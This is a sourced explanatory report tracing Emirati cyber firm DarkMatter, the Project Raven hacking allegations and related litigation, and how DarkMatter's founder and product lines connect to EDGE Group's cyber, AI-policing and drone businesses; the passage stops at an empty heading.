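# DarkMatter, Project Raven and the origins of EDGE Group's cyber business

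## How DarkMatter's founder and businesses connect to EDGE

DarkMatter was a cybersecurity company in Abu Dhabi that worked mostly for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The Emirati businessman Faisal Al Bannai founded it in the mid-2010s. In November 2019 he became the first chief executive of EDGE, a state-owned conglomerate that the UAE had just assembled from 25 defence companies. He is now its chairman. EDGE sells missiles, armoured vehicles and ships, as well as cybersecurity services and encrypted phones.

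EDGE's links to DarkMatter matter because of Project Raven, a UAE surveillance operation that, Reuters reported in 2019, employed former US intelligence operatives. That reporting may concern the past of EDGE's own companies if DarkMatter's staff and products ended up in EDGE, but the connection is much looser if only the founder moved across.

The strength of the evidence varies considerably among EDGE companies. A shared founder is the weakest link, since executives can change jobs without taking a business with them. A product that keeps its name under a new owner is stronger evidence, as are managers who hold the same posts at a new firm. A documented transfer of a named company to a named owner is the strongest evidence.

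### Al Bannai and DarkMatter

Al Bannai made his money in mobile phones with Axiom Telecom, a retailer and distributor he founded in 1997, and turned to cybersecurity after its success. The Associated Press report *UAE cyber firm DarkMatter slowly steps out of the shadows* (Gambrell, 2018) dates DarkMatter's start to 2015, while Reuters' *DarkMatter, a UAE cyber-security company, is recruiting from the West* (2018) dates it to late 2014.

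Both reports draw on interviews that Al Bannai gave at the company's headquarters in early 2018. By then DarkMatter had about 650 employees, more than three times its original workforce, and research centres in China, Finland and Toronto. Government bodies accounted for 80% of its business. That year, DarkMatter Group announced that its revenue had doubled to $400 million. It had hired executives from Intel and BlackBerry, as well as former staff of the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service.

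Al Bannai, DarkMatter's chief executive, told Reuters that the company gave the government defensive tools and no offensive technology. A UAE government representative was not available to comment to Reuters on his statements. He said the same to Gambrell, and pointed to a secure mobile phone called Katim, Arabic for "silence", as a sign of the firm's interests. Some of the work he described went beyond protecting networks. A subsidiary called Pegasus (unrelated to the Israeli spyware of that name) had a "big data" contract with the Dubai police, and Al Bannai's example suggested that officers could pool hours of surveillance video to track anyone in the emirate.

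Later in 2018 the company reorganised under a new chief executive, Karim Sabbagh, with Al Bannai staying on as managing director.

### The sale and the launch of EDGE

On 24 October 2019, Al Bannai announced that he was selling all of DarkMatter's assets and capabilities in the UAE and abroad. He was concluding purchase agreements with several parties and would give up his own stake by the end of the year, according to CXO Insight Middle East's *DarkMatter Group Announces Multi-Party Agreements To Divest All Assets* (2019). He did not name the buyers or disclose the prices.

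EDGE launched twelve days later, on 5 November, at a ceremony in Abu Dhabi. *UAE combines defence manufacturers into new Edge group*, by Cranny-Evans for the defence publisher Janes, described a group with revenue of more than $5 billion. Its members included the armoured-vehicle makers Nimr and Al Jasoor, Abu Dhabi Ship Building and the aircraft maintenance company AMMROC. Al Bannai said the group should give the UAE sovereignty in defence, export advanced technology and behave like a startup. EDGE sorted its companies into five clusters, including Cyber Defence, so it had a cyber business from its first day, while the sale of DarkMatter was still in progress.

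Two weeks later, *UAE defence group CEO Faisal Al Bannai sells cyber-consultancy DarkMatter* (2019), an article on the trade site Consultancy-me.com, presented his new job as a likely reason for the sale. But it also noted the bad publicity DarkMatter had faced that year over the surveillance allegations, which the company denied. The article said that the buyers were unnamed private equity firms and that many of DarkMatter's senior managers stayed when Al Bannai and Sabbagh left.

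DarkMatter and EDGE are certainly linked through DarkMatter's founder, Al Bannai, and the link is very close in time. On this account, though, DarkMatter's business went somewhere other than EDGE. Al Bannai took charge of some 12,000 people at EDGE, and most of the companies they worked for have no known past connection to DarkMatter.

### BEACON RED and SIGN4L

As far as EDGE's announcements show, its cyber and electronic warfare cluster consisted of two companies before 2022. SIGN4L sells electronic warfare and intelligence systems, which armed forces use to detect, exploit or disrupt an opponent's radio and radar signals. BEACON RED sells cyber services and training in security and intelligence.

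Breaking Defense's *CEO* (2021), an interview with BEACON RED's chief executive Mauricio De Almeida, describes the company's services in more detail. One service, iTHREAT, collects material from the open internet and the dark web and warns customers about leaked passwords, exposed network designs and weaknesses in their products. BEACON RED also offered a portable cyber range, a simulated copy of a customer's network where staff can run malicious software and practise their response without endangering the real system. It developed the range with the US company Quali and first showed it in 2021 at IDEX, an Abu Dhabi arms fair. It also offered language courses, professional training and help with selecting personnel. EDGE Group calls the company its "national security provider" and sent it to sponsor part of a hackers' conference in Amsterdam, partly to recruit.

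BEACON RED's origins are harder to establish. Naukrigulf's *Beacon Red*, an employer profile on a job site, dates the company to 2018. If that is right, it existed alongside DarkMatter for about a year before EDGE was formed. But employer profiles are poor evidence for corporate history, and this one names no founder or parent company.

DarkMatter and BEACON RED sold some similar services. DarkMatter had a division for government security work and another for education, and BEACON RED's training and preparedness services would have fitted into either. But many government contractors sell such services. Without evidence of a shared product, a transfer or a named group of staff, the only supported link between DarkMatter and either BEACON RED or SIGN4L is Al Bannai's position at the head of EDGE.

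### From DarkMatter to DIGITAL14

DIGITAL14 came into public view in January 2020, a few weeks after Al Bannai's deadline for selling DarkMatter. Security MEA's *Digital14 appoints Elham Al Qasim as CEO* described it as wholly owned by the Abu Dhabi Developmental Holding Company, a state holding company, and as part of the government's effort to diversify the economy. The announcement did not mention DarkMatter. By the end of February, DIGITAL14 had a contract to provide cybersecurity for Malaffi, Abu Dhabi's health records exchange, according to dated news items in Security MEA's *Digital14*.

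Digital14 was a new company with a cybersecurity practice ready for customers, so it presumably got the practice from elsewhere, and its products point to DarkMatter. In February 2021, Digital14's *Ultra-secure messaging app now available to protect UAE businesses and government* (2021) announced a new release of KATIM Messenger, an encrypted chat application for businesses and government bodies. Katim was also the brand of the phone that Al Bannai had presented in 2018 as proof that DarkMatter's work was defensive. Channel Post MEA's *DarkMatter to focus on digital security at GITEX* reported that DarkMatter was promoting the phone and a suite of secure communications at the GITEX technology fair in Dubai.

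The careers of two managers also suggest that parts of DarkMatter moved to DIGITAL14. On 24 July 2019 DarkMatter Group (2019) announced the appointment of Nilesh Patel, from Palo Alto Networks, as executive vice president of Secure Solutions and Joshua Knight, from Cognizant, as executive vice president of Cyber Defense. Patel had the same title at DIGITAL14 when he presented KATIM Messenger in 2021. TahawulTech, a regional technology news site, lists Knight as DIGITAL14's executive vice president for Cyber Defence. One executive changing employer would show very little, but it is hard to explain why two who were appointed on the same day would hold the same titles at the next company, with one of them selling DarkMatter's signature brand, unless their departments moved with them.

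Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Digital14*, a profile by a non-governmental organisation that tracks companies' conduct, states outright that DIGITAL14 took over DarkMatter in 2021, becoming its parent company and distributing its products. The companion profile, *DarkMatter*, gives the same year and adds that DIGITAL14 is now KATIM. However, 2021 is doubtful as the start of the transfer, because DIGITAL14 was already signing cybersecurity contracts in early 2020. The businesses may have moved over in stages, or outsiders may only have noticed the change in 2021.

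The sale contract is missing from the evidence. Al Bannai never named the 2019 buyers, and "private equity firms" is an odd description for a state holding company. The holding company may have bought directly, bought later from someone else, or been one of several purchasers. Products and staff strongly link DarkMatter to DIGITAL14, and an outside organisation's statement supports the connection. The ownership record has a gap of about three months between the announcement of the sale and the first appearance of DIGITAL14 under state control.

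### KATIM goes to EDGE, CPX to G42

The path into EDGE is documented from this point. In 2022 the group added DIGITAL14 to its cyber cluster, announcing the move in *EDGE Significantly Expands Cyber Capabilities to Include Secure Communications Solutions*. DIGITAL14 had four business units: networks, "ultra secure" mobile devices, applications and satellite communications. EDGE advertised their use of quantum-resistant cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand even a future quantum computer.

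That October EDGE renamed the company KATIM. At the launch in Abu Dhabi's Emirates Palace hotel, Al Bannai, by now chairman, called it "a major development" for the group. Three years after announcing the sale of DarkMatter, he chaired a company named after DarkMatter's best-known product. EDGE Group's *EDGE Rebrands Its Secure Communications Capability As KATIM* (2022) refers to a "reimagining" of the brand, which implies that the brand was older than the company. EDGE did not say who had created the brand, and did not mention DarkMatter in either announcement.

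However, EDGE did not get everything DIGITAL14 had built. CPX, a cybersecurity services firm, opened in Abu Dhabi in early 2022. Consultancy-me.com's *Homegrown cyber firm CPX partners with consulting arm of KPMG* (2022) describes it as a spin-off from "D14", short for DIGITAL14, with around 300 employees, although Gulf News presented it simply as a new company. CPX advises companies and government bodies on security, assesses their defences and runs protective systems for them. Because of the split, it never joined EDGE. The Abu Dhabi artificial intelligence group G42 bought it in 2024, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE cybersecurity firm CPX acquires AI innovator spiderSilk*, and by May 2025 it had more than 600 specialists.

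The table compares the five divisions DarkMatter advertised in July 2019 with what came later, to make the split clearer. The last column is partly inferred. CPX's descent from DIGITAL14 is documented, but its match with the old Cyber Defense division is inferred from the similar services they sold.

| DarkMatter division, July 2019 | What it sold | DIGITAL14, 2020–21 | From 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
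| Secure Solutions | Encrypted communications | Secure Solutions, under Patel; KATIM Messenger | KATIM, part of EDGE |
| Cyber Defense | Protection of networks against attack | Cyber Defence, under Knight; the Malaffi contract | Probably CPX, part of G42 since 2024 |
| DigitalX1 | Advice on digital transformation | Similar advice, under DIGITAL14's own name | No successor named |
| DigitalE1 | Digital and cybersecurity education | No successor named | No successor named |
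| Government Solutions | Defence and security work for governments | No successor named | No successor named |

Government Solutions, in the bottom row, was the division devoted to state clients, and neither EDGE nor DIGITAL14 has said in these announcements what happened to it. DIGITAL14 had over 1,000 staff under Al Qasim, according to the World Economic Forum's *Elham AlQasim*, and about 300 of them would have gone to CPX. Many of the others could have moved to EDGE, but how many did, and what they had worked on before, is not public.

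KATIM is thus the only EDGE company with a well-supported descent from DarkMatter, through the secure-communications line. It would be a guess to say that EDGE inherited all of DarkMatter's activities, and the history of CPX shows that at least some of the cyber services business ended up in a different group.

### ORYXLABS

EDGE's next cybersecurity purchase, in July 2023, was ORYXLABS, an Abu Dhabi company founded in 2020. ORYXLABS sells modular cybersecurity products built using data science, artificial intelligence and security research. EDGE had a Cyber Defence cluster at its launch in 2019 and had owned DIGITAL14 since 2022, so a trade headline that month was wrong to call the deal its first move into cybersecurity. EDGE Group's *EDGE Expands its Portfolio with Acquisition of Leading Cybersecurity Company, OryxLabs* refers to an "ongoing expansion" into the field.

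There is no documentation of a transfer from DarkMatter to ORYXLABS, although the transfer from ORYXLABS's previous owners to EDGE is well documented. EDGE named neither the founders nor the seller in its announcement. The timing is suspicious because ORYXLABS was founded in 2020, just when DarkMatter's people and assets were moving elsewhere. But Abu Dhabi is a small market where a state-backed cyber industry was growing fast, and a company that opened there in 2020 could have hired from anywhere.

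### Two official biographies

EDGE also leaves DarkMatter out of its biography of its chairman. EDGE Group's *His Excellency Faisal Al Bannai*, from late 2024, covers his time as EDGE's chief executive and his founding of Axiom Telecom, whose annual turnover it gives as $2.5 billion. It also lists his current posts as secretary general of the Advanced Technology Research Council, the Abu Dhabi government body that directs research in fields such as artificial intelligence and cryptography, and as adviser to the UAE president on advanced technology, a post he has held since April 2024 with the rank of minister. The awards and rankings in the biography include several from the business press between 2017 and 2019, when he was running or overseeing DarkMatter.

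The United Arab Emirates University, on whose council he sits, has published a biography that does name DarkMatter. It calls him the group's founder and credits him with leading its long-term growth and overseeing its operations. It lists him as EDGE's chief executive, so it probably dates from before he became chairman in January 2022. Its figures are unusable because it runs "400m" into "$650 million", apparently garbling DarkMatter's $400 million in revenue and 650 employees.

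An official biography is publicity, and by 2024 there were obvious reasons to leave out DarkMatter, which had become associated with Project Raven. The omission is evidence of how EDGE wants to present its chairman, but it has no bearing on which businesses changed hands. Al Bannai's role as founder was never a secret. He gave interviews about it and signed the sale announcement as "Founder and Managing Director".

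## What Reuters reported about Project Raven

In January 2019 the Reuters journalists Christopher Bing and Joel Schectman published an investigation into Project Raven, reporting that the Emiratis had moved the operation to DarkMatter in 2016. Late in 2019, further Reuters reporting led Loujain al-Hathloul, a Saudi women's rights campaigner, to conclude that Raven had hacked her iPhone.

DarkMatter had faced similar allegations in 2016, when The Intercept reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the company, that DarkMatter was looking for flaws in devices so that it could install malicious software on them. Axios' *Mozilla thwarts alleged spy's bid to guard web security* (2019) credits Jenna McLaughlin of The Intercept alongside the two Reuters reporters. Al Bannai's assurances that DarkMatter supplied no offensive technology date from early 2018, so they may have been a response to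 The Intercept's report but not to Reuters', which had not yet been published.

### How the work reached DarkMatter

Much of what is public about the operation's early years comes from a lawsuit al-Hathloul later brought in the United States. In *Opinion and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Karin Immergut summarised al-Hathloul's allegations and took them as true, as US courts do when deciding whether a case may go ahead.

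Reuters reported that the UAE hired CyberPoint, a cybersecurity company in Maryland, in about 2009. CyberPoint recruited Americans from the NSA and other parts of US intelligence. The work required US licences, which allowed the company to help the UAE defend its networks but not to hack individuals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that represents al-Hathloul, gives a later date in its case page *AlHathloul v. DarkMatter Group* (2022). It says the UAE hired CyberPoint after the Arab Spring protests that began in December 2010. The UAE may have signed the contract before the protests and turned the programme on its critics afterwards.

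CyberPoint's work seems to have included hacking, whatever its licences allowed. Reuters reported that a Maryland contractor had recruited an American named Stroud to help the Emiratis launch hacking operations. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also describes offensive intelligence collection under the US company. If these accounts are right, DarkMatter took over an operation that was already offensive. The handover mattered because the US rules that bound CyberPoint did not directly cover DarkMatter, an Emirati company.

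Reuters dated the handover to 2016, while al-Hathloul placed it between December 2015 and February 2016. She named three former CyberPoint employees who became senior managers at DarkMatter. Marc Baier led Raven at CyberPoint from 2012 to 2015 and held executive posts at DarkMatter from about January 2016 until November 2019. Ryan Adams, a software engineer, was at times DarkMatter's director of cyber operations and also left in November 2019. Daniel Gericke helped manage DarkMatter's hacking operations until late 2018.

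It is less clear who gave these men their orders. According to testimony in the lawsuit, DarkMatter lent them to a UAE government unit, the Cyber Intelligence Operations group, to carry out Raven. They kept their DarkMatter email addresses and staff benefits and continued to work in the same building as other DarkMatter employees, which suggests the loan changed little from day to day. But if Raven belonged to the government unit, it would not have been among the assets that Al Bannai put up for sale in October 2019.

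### People, documents and inference

*Top Level Module Committee Response to Dark Matter Root Inclusion Request Appeal* (Rescorla, 2020), a ruling written for the browser maker Mozilla, quoted several passages of the Reuters investigation. Some of these passages rest on much better evidence than others.

Stroud worked on the programme before and after DarkMatter took it over. She and other Americans involved told Reuters that soon after the takeover, the programme went too far by targeting US citizens. They had first-hand knowledge of the operation, but they also had reason to present their own roles favourably.

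Reuters also reviewed documents from the programme, which are harder to dispute. They showed that by June 2017 Raven had broken into the phone of Nadia Mansoor, who lived in Abu Dhabi, and had given her the code name Purple Egret. Reuters reported that Raven did this with Karma, a tool for breaking into iPhones anywhere in the world. In 2017 her husband was convicted in a secret trial of damaging the country's unity and sentenced to ten years in prison. Reuters relied on one unnamed person for its report that he was in solitary confinement and his health was failing.

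How the UAE used the information is mostly a matter of inference. A record of a hacked phone shows that someone wanted to watch its owner, but not who read the messages or whether they led to an arrest.

Courthouse News, summarising Reuters, lists human rights activists, academics, journalists and critics of the government as targets, and EFF adds rival foreign leaders. Schectman and Bing (2021), in *Ex-U.S. intel operatives admit hacking American networks for UAE*, wrote that the team acted at the behest of the UAE's monarchy, which fits the testimony about a government unit.

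DarkMatter called the allegations "baseless and defamatory" and told Mozilla that its chief executive had refuted them in the media. It added that no country where it operated had cited it for breaking the law.

### Mozilla refuses to trust DarkMatter

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was deciding at the time whether to trust DarkMatter's web certificates. When someone opens a secure website, the browser checks a certificate that confirms the site's identity. Companies known as certificate authorities issue these certificates, and each browser maker keeps a list of the authorities it trusts. A dishonest authority could issue a certificate to an impostor, which might then read private traffic.

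DarkMatter had applied to join Mozilla's list in December 2017 with four top-level certificates, two in its own name and two in the UAE's. SecurityWeek reported that the company could already issue certificates under QuoVadis, an established authority. According to DarkMatter, its application passed Mozilla's policy and technical reviews in January 2019, the month of the Reuters investigation. In February, Wayne Thayer, who managed the certificate programme, opened a public discussion on whether Mozilla should trust the company. EFF argued against trusting DarkMatter, saying it had a business interest in undermining encryption.

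On 9 July, after more than four months of discussion, Thayer recommended that Mozilla refuse the application and stop trusting six certificates that DarkMatter already had. His colleague Kathleen Wilson agreed. Thayer had said at the outset that he knew of no direct evidence that DarkMatter had misused a certificate, but he thought misuse likely because the reports of spying were credible. Mozilla's policy allowed it to refuse an application based on risk to users alone. The decision was a judgment about DarkMatter as a company and did not establish that it had hacked anyone.

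DarkMatter appealed, pointing to two successful outside audits of its certificate business. It accused Thayer of a conflict of interest, since most of Mozilla's income came from search engine companies with a stake in the certificate market. It also argued that the certificate business, by then called DigitalTrust, was legally separate from the security business. Thayer had already rejected that argument. DarkMatter had confirmed that Al Bannai was the group's sole beneficial shareholder and also controlled DigitalTrust, so Thayer doubted that the two could act independently.

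In February 2020, Mozilla's appeal committee found this reasonable and dismissed the appeal, in a decision written by Rescorla. DigitalTrust could still issue certificates under another authority that kept the keys and did the checking. Al Bannai was running EDGE by then, but Thayer's reasoning does not easily apply to EDGE, because he was concerned about one man owning both companies and EDGE is owned by the state.

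### Three operatives settle with the US government

On 14 September 2021 the US Justice Department announced a deal with Baier, Adams and Gericke. HSToday's *Three Former U.S. Intelligence Community and Military Personnel to Pay $1.68M* describes it as a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges but hold off pursuing them while the defendants keep to its terms. The men agreed to pay $1,685,000 between them. Star-Advertiser's *3 former U.S. officials charged in United Arab Emirates hacking scheme* reports that the three-year agreement also required them to cooperate with investigators and cut their ties with UAE intelligence and law enforcement agencies.

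The case combined hacking offences with breaches of US arms-export law. The Record's *US fines former NSA employees who provided hacker-for-hire services to UAE* explains that Americans need a State Department licence to provide defence services to a foreign government. The three men had none for this work. The department had never before charged hacking as a violation of the arms-traffic regulations, according to Lawfare, which called the outcome "extraordinarily lenient".

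The agreement is much stronger evidence than the press reports because the men signed a statement of facts. They admitted that, while working at CyberPoint and DarkMatter, they knowingly conspired to break US laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to court documents cited in CM Trade Law's *Three Former U.S. Intelligence Community and Military Personnel to Pay $1.68 Million* (2021), they were senior managers between 2016 and 2019 at a UAE company that supported and carried out hacking for the UAE government.

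The admissions in the agreement confirm Reuters's central claim, that former US operatives hacked for the UAE while working at an Emirati company. DarkMatter was not a party to the agreement, but the admissions are hard to reconcile with Al Bannai's 2018 statement that the company gave the government only defensive tools, unless the hacking counts as the government's own work, done by borrowed staff. DarkMatter has since argued roughly this in court.

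### Al-Hathloul's lawsuit

Al-Hathloul sued DarkMatter and the three men in a federal court in Oregon on 9 December 2021. She had campaigned against Saudi Arabia's ban on women driving and against its male guardianship system. She alleges that UAE officers arrested her in Abu Dhabi in March 2018 and sent her to Saudi Arabia, where interrogators tortured her. Taipei Times (2021) reported that she spent almost three years in Saudi jails and was still under a travel ban when she sued.

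Former employees of the programme identified her as a target, according to *U.S. Export of Cybersurveillance to Repressive Regimes*, a case page by the Center for Justice and Accountability, another group that represents her. The evidence linking the hack to her arrest is more circumstantial. She alleges that her interrogators mentioned details of her communications that came from her phone, and that the Saudi charges against her cited her contacts with human rights advocates abroad. Saudi officials could have learned of some of those contacts in other ways, since she campaigned publicly under her own name.

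Most of the litigation so far has been about whether an American court can hear the case. Immergut dismissed the first complaint in March 2023 because it showed too little connection with the United States. Al-Hathloul then added allegations that she had taken her iPhone to the US for five days in late 2017, for a human rights conference, and that the defendants had extracted data from it while she was there. In July 2025 Immergut ruled that these allegations and the defendants' alleged use of American hacking technology were enough, and let the computer-fraud claims against all four defendants proceed. Citing foreign policy concerns, she dismissed a separate claim accusing the three men of persecution as a crime against humanity. EFF says no human rights case of this kind had got so far under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

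The defendants asked for permission to appeal before trial. DarkMatter Group's *Defendants' Joint Motion for Certification of Interlocutory Appeal* (2025) argued that the ruling would expose anyone who tracks a device to lawsuits wherever its owner travelled, and that this could affect ordinary online shops. Al-Hathloul's lawyers filed their opposition on 30 September, according to EFF's *AlHathloul v. DarkMatter* (2025).

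A day later DarkMatter answered her allegations one by one. The table shows its response to the most important.

| Al-Hathloul's allegation | DarkMatter's answer, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| The UAE moved Project Raven from CyberPoint to DarkMatter | Denies it |
| Baier, Adams and Gericke became DarkMatter employees | Admits it |
| DarkMatter paid US companies for software to break into iPhones | Says it lacks the knowledge to respond, and therefore denies it |
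| The defendants took private data from her iPhone | Denies it |
| The surveillance contributed to her arrest and torture | Says it lacks the knowledge to respond, and therefore denies it |

DarkMatter's answer about payments is odd, since a company would normally know what it had bought. But lawyers often answer this way to avoid committing a client early in a case, and DarkMatter may no longer have had the records, because it had sold off its business by then.

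DarkMatter Group (2025) also argued that it "had nothing to do with" any UAE government operation involving al-Hathloul and had merely seconded staff to the government as a contractor. It claimed immunity as well, saying it had acted as an agent of the UAE. A defendant may plead both defences in case one fails. Both place responsibility for any hacking with the state, without relying on Al Bannai's claim that DarkMatter's work was purely defensive. The UAE is not a defendant, so it has not had to answer the complaint.

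The suit still appears to be open. The Center for Justice and Accountability lists it as active, but on an undated page whose case history stops in May 2023. When DarkMatter filed its answer, the court had decided that al-Hathloul could try to prove the company hacked her, but not whether it had.

### The timing

The hacking that Reuters described in January 2019 took place before EDGE launched on 5 November 2019. Raven had hacked Nadia Mansoor's phone by June 2017, and the UAE arrested al-Hathloul in March 2018.

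According to DarkMatter's own filing, Baier held supervisory posts there until about November 2019, the month EDGE launched. Al-Hathloul says Adams left that same month. Those dates are consistent with the break-up of DarkMatter, which Al Bannai had announced in late October. They don't show where the rest of Raven's staff went or whether the government unit continued without DarkMatter. EDGE and its companies are not defendants in the lawsuit and were not parties to the 2021 settlement.

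## EDGE's cyber and AI work and the case made by its critics

EDGE sells encrypted phones, network equipment and security software, mostly through KATIM and ORYXLABS, which joined the group in 2022 and 2023. It also supplies artificial intelligence (AI) for policing and plans to build autonomous drones with the US company Anduril. Its critics have focused on the drones and the UAE's record of sending arms to foreign wars. They have paid much less attention to the cyber products, which are most closely connected to DarkMatter.

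### Encrypted phones and networks

KATIM's X3M phone runs the company's own operating system. The Spanish laboratory Layakk tested it in 2025 under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, and passed it. *Certification Report* (2026), from CCN, the cryptology centre of Spain's intelligence service, recommends certifying the phone on that basis. The X3M derives its main encryption key from two separate chips, so a flaw in one should not expose the owner's data. It erases itself after too many wrong passwords and checks the digital signature on every software update before installing it.

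Layakk looked for weaknesses that an attacker with basic skills and resources could exploit, but a state hacking team with a tool like Karma is far more capable. The evaluation left out the phone's apps, presumably including KATIM Messenger. The pass also applies only if an administrator enforces certain settings, such as a screen-lock password and a ban on apps from unknown sources.

KATIM's other main product is the Gateway, a network encryptor. An organisation puts one at each end of a connection between two sites, and the devices encrypt everything sent between them. EDGE's *KATIM Gateway 9001* describes a model for small offices that handles up to one gigabit per second. Two of these devices agree on a key using both a conventional method and one designed to resist quantum computers, a combination usually chosen so that an attacker would have to break both. Customers can use published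 encryption standards or a national set of ciphers. National ciphers reduce a government's dependence on foreign designs, but usually fewer outside experts have checked them for mistakes.

In October 2025 the Emirati telecoms operator du said it was putting KATIM's encryption into its core network. TechAfrica News (2025) described KATIM's Gateway as "developed and manufactured in the UAE". But in 2026 KATIM signed an agreement with Kerno, an Emirati maker of computer hardware, to produce the devices there. According to Gulf News, the "first phase of in-country production" will cover two portable models, the X9001 and X9001-R, followed by the larger X9011. Either the earlier description was premature or it referred to more limited work, such as final assembly. Local production matters to security customers because someone could tamper with a device in a foreign factory or on its way to the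 buyer.

### Breach detection and the Cybersecurity Council

EDGE also signed a memorandum with the UAE Cybersecurity Council, the government body responsible for national cyber defence, at the GITEX Global technology fair in October 2025. The memorandum covers joint research, information sharing, training and cooperation in responding to attacks. Al Defaiya's *EDGE, UAE Cybersecurity Council Strengthen National Cyber Resilience* (2025) gives no budget or specific projects, so the memorandum is better evidence of a closer relationship than of any particular work.

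At the same fair, ORYXLABS launched ECHO, which detects break-ins by watching a customer's network traffic from outside. It monitors the domain name system, the internet's address book, especially closely because malicious software often has to look up the server that controls it. ECHO uses machine learning to block attacks early, and can also detect passwords and personal data leaving the network.

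A month later ORYXLABS added DARK EYE. Condor's *EDGE Unveils DARK EYE, a Dark Web Monitoring and Brand Protection Platform* describes AI-assisted software that searches the dark web and social media for customers' leaked passwords and exposed systems. BEACON RED's iTHREAT service already offered something close to this in 2021.

### Protecting messages and intercepting them

Encryption protects a message while it travels. The sender's device scrambles it with a key, and only a device with the right key can unscramble it, so someone tapping the line can't read it. An eavesdropper therefore usually targets the phone or the service instead. Someone who breaks into a phone can read messages before the phone encrypts them or after it decrypts them. The operator of a messaging app writes its software and can have it copy what users send.

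US officials and a New York Times investigation identified ToTok, an Emirati messaging app, as a spying tool, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Emirati messaging app ToTok revealed to be spying tool; incl. company comments*. The organisation asked DarkMatter about allegations that it had produced the app and published the company's response.

Defenders and attackers need many of the same skills because both look for flaws in software that its makers have missed. A defender reports the flaw so that it can be repaired, while an attacker keeps it secret and writes a program to exploit it. According to The Intercept (2016), DarkMatter wanted such flaws to track people anywhere in the UAE. The security researcher Simone Margaritelli called the plan "big brother on steroids". A company making secure phones would also value people with that expertise, so it is hard to tell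 from a team's skills whether it is working on defence or attack.

KATIM's customers therefore have to trust the company as well as its encryption. A phone that accepts only signed updates keeps out strangers, but whoever controls the signing key can still change its software. Digital Trends' *DarkMatter says its Katim phone is secure enough for heads of state* shows how DarkMatter was already marketing the phone in 2017. Heads of state are also prime targets for eavesdropping by intelligence services. Still, there appears to be no public evidence that KATIM has spied on its customers.

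ORYXLABS does sell at least one product for investigating people, called UNMASK. EDGE launched it at an arms fair in Rio de Janeiro in April 2025 to help police and national security agencies counter malicious activity by anonymous users online (EDGE, 2025). An anonymous account may belong to a fraudster or a dissident, and the UAE has jailed people for peaceful criticism, so how a customer uses UNMASK probably matters more than how it works.

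### Crystal Ball in São Paulo

In January 2024 the Brazilian state of São Paulo agreed to test an EDGE policing project called Crystal Ball. ANBA, a news agency covering Brazil and the Arab world, reported that the trial would last six months and cover the centre of the state capital. The project would combine smart cameras, drones and AI with a military-style command system to help police find trouble spots, support victims and decide where to send officers. After the trial, the partners would draw up a plan for the rest of the state.

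TRENDS MENA's *EDGE Group, São Paulo government partner on public security initiative* describes the trial as a proof of concept with three targets, all of which involve organising data from different systems. These are modest technical goals that a system could meet without preventing any crime.

Neither EDGE nor the state government seems to have published the results. Before six months had passed, on 2 May 2024, São Paulo's security secretary, Guilherme Derrite, and EDGE's chief executive, Hamad Al Marar, signed a document to start work on a wider agreement, according to Defesa Aérea & Naval's *Governo de São Paulo assina acordo de parceria com EDGE Group* (2024). Both sides evidently wanted to continue, but the document is not evidence that the trial had worked.

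The fullest criticism of the project comes from an undergraduate thesis at São Paulo State University (UNESP). *Implicações Geopolíticas do Emprego da Inteligência Artificial em Cenários de Segurança* (Figueiredo, 2025) puts the investment at about $15 million. Earlier systems in the state needed high-resolution cameras, but a police major quoted in the thesis said any camera could join Crystal Ball because EDGE's software would add the facial recognition. The project also aimed to connect police body cameras. Officers would then approach people with criminal records or "suspicious behaviour" before a crime took place.

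Figueiredo argues that if the police have watched some groups more closely than others, predictive policing software that learns from their data will send them back to the same people. Figueiredo's other main argument is that Brazil becomes dependent on foreign suppliers, providing the data and a place to test the technology while companies abroad keep the expertise and the control.

The thesis supports the first argument with errors by Smart Sampa, a separate camera system run by the city. Smart Sampa misidentified an elderly volunteer at a health clinic as a fugitive rapist and flagged a police corporal as wanted for murder. These errors are good reasons to worry about facial recognition in São Paulo, but they are not evidence about the accuracy of EDGE's software. The argument about dependence is plausible, though it would apply to almost any foreign supplier. It would be stronger with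 contract terms showing where the data goes and who may use it. Figueiredo's chapter on EDGE relies mainly on press reports, company releases and government publications, and it does not mention DarkMatter.

Weak legal controls are a more immediate problem. Crystal Ball is part of a larger state surveillance programme, Muralha Paulista ("São Paulo Wall"), which the state government expected more than 500 municipalities to join by the end of 2025. An investigation by the news outlet Agência Pública, carried by Brasil de Fato, found that the programme had run for over eighteen months without a decree to regulate it. Officers could consult confidential information without a judge's permission, and no rules limited what they could do with their access. By the time the state formally established the programme in September 2024, the Crystal Ball trial was due to have ended.

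### The Anduril drones

EDGE and Anduril announced their joint venture on 13 November 2025. Its first product is Omen, a drone that takes off vertically and then flies like an aeroplane. In a joint statement published by Zawya, the companies said the UAE would take the first 50. EDGE is putting in nearly $200 million, on top of the $850 million Anduril has spent on autonomy software and drones of this size. The companies plan to reach full production by the end of 2028, with a factory in Abu Dhabi supplying the UAE and other allies and one in Ohio supplying US customers.

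The AI comes from Anduril, whose Lattice software lets several Omens coordinate their routes, share sensor data and adjust their behaviour during a flight. Privacy International's *Dual-use tech* says that Lattice also runs surveillance towers on the US border with Mexico and can operate lethal munitions. EDGE will get access to Lattice for existing and new products within the venture, so the deal could affect far more than one drone.

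The military tasks the companies list for Omen include maritime surveillance, carrying supplies, relaying communications and detecting threats from the air, and none involves attacking a target. Critics call it an autonomous weapon. That label is premature given what the companies have announced, but it may prove right, because Omen can carry heavy and varied payloads and its software already controls weapons elsewhere. The OECD's *US-UAE Joint Venture to Develop AI-Powered Autonomous Military Drones* (2025), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, also cites the risk of autonomous weapons. But AI generated the entry's summary, and the OECD warns that the monitor does not represent its official views.

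The venture needs approval from both governments. Army Recognition's *Anduril and EDGE launch Omen hybrid-electric VTOL drone in UAE-US joint venture* and Defence Industry Europe's *EDGE and Anduril to launch joint venture in UAE* described the approvals as pending. Neither government appears to have announced a decision since, but this is weak evidence of a delay because the US does not normally publish individual export licences. The aircraft was also unfinished when the companies announced it. A week later, The Washington Times (2025) reported that the newest version had not yet flown with its new powertrain.

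### The argument from state control

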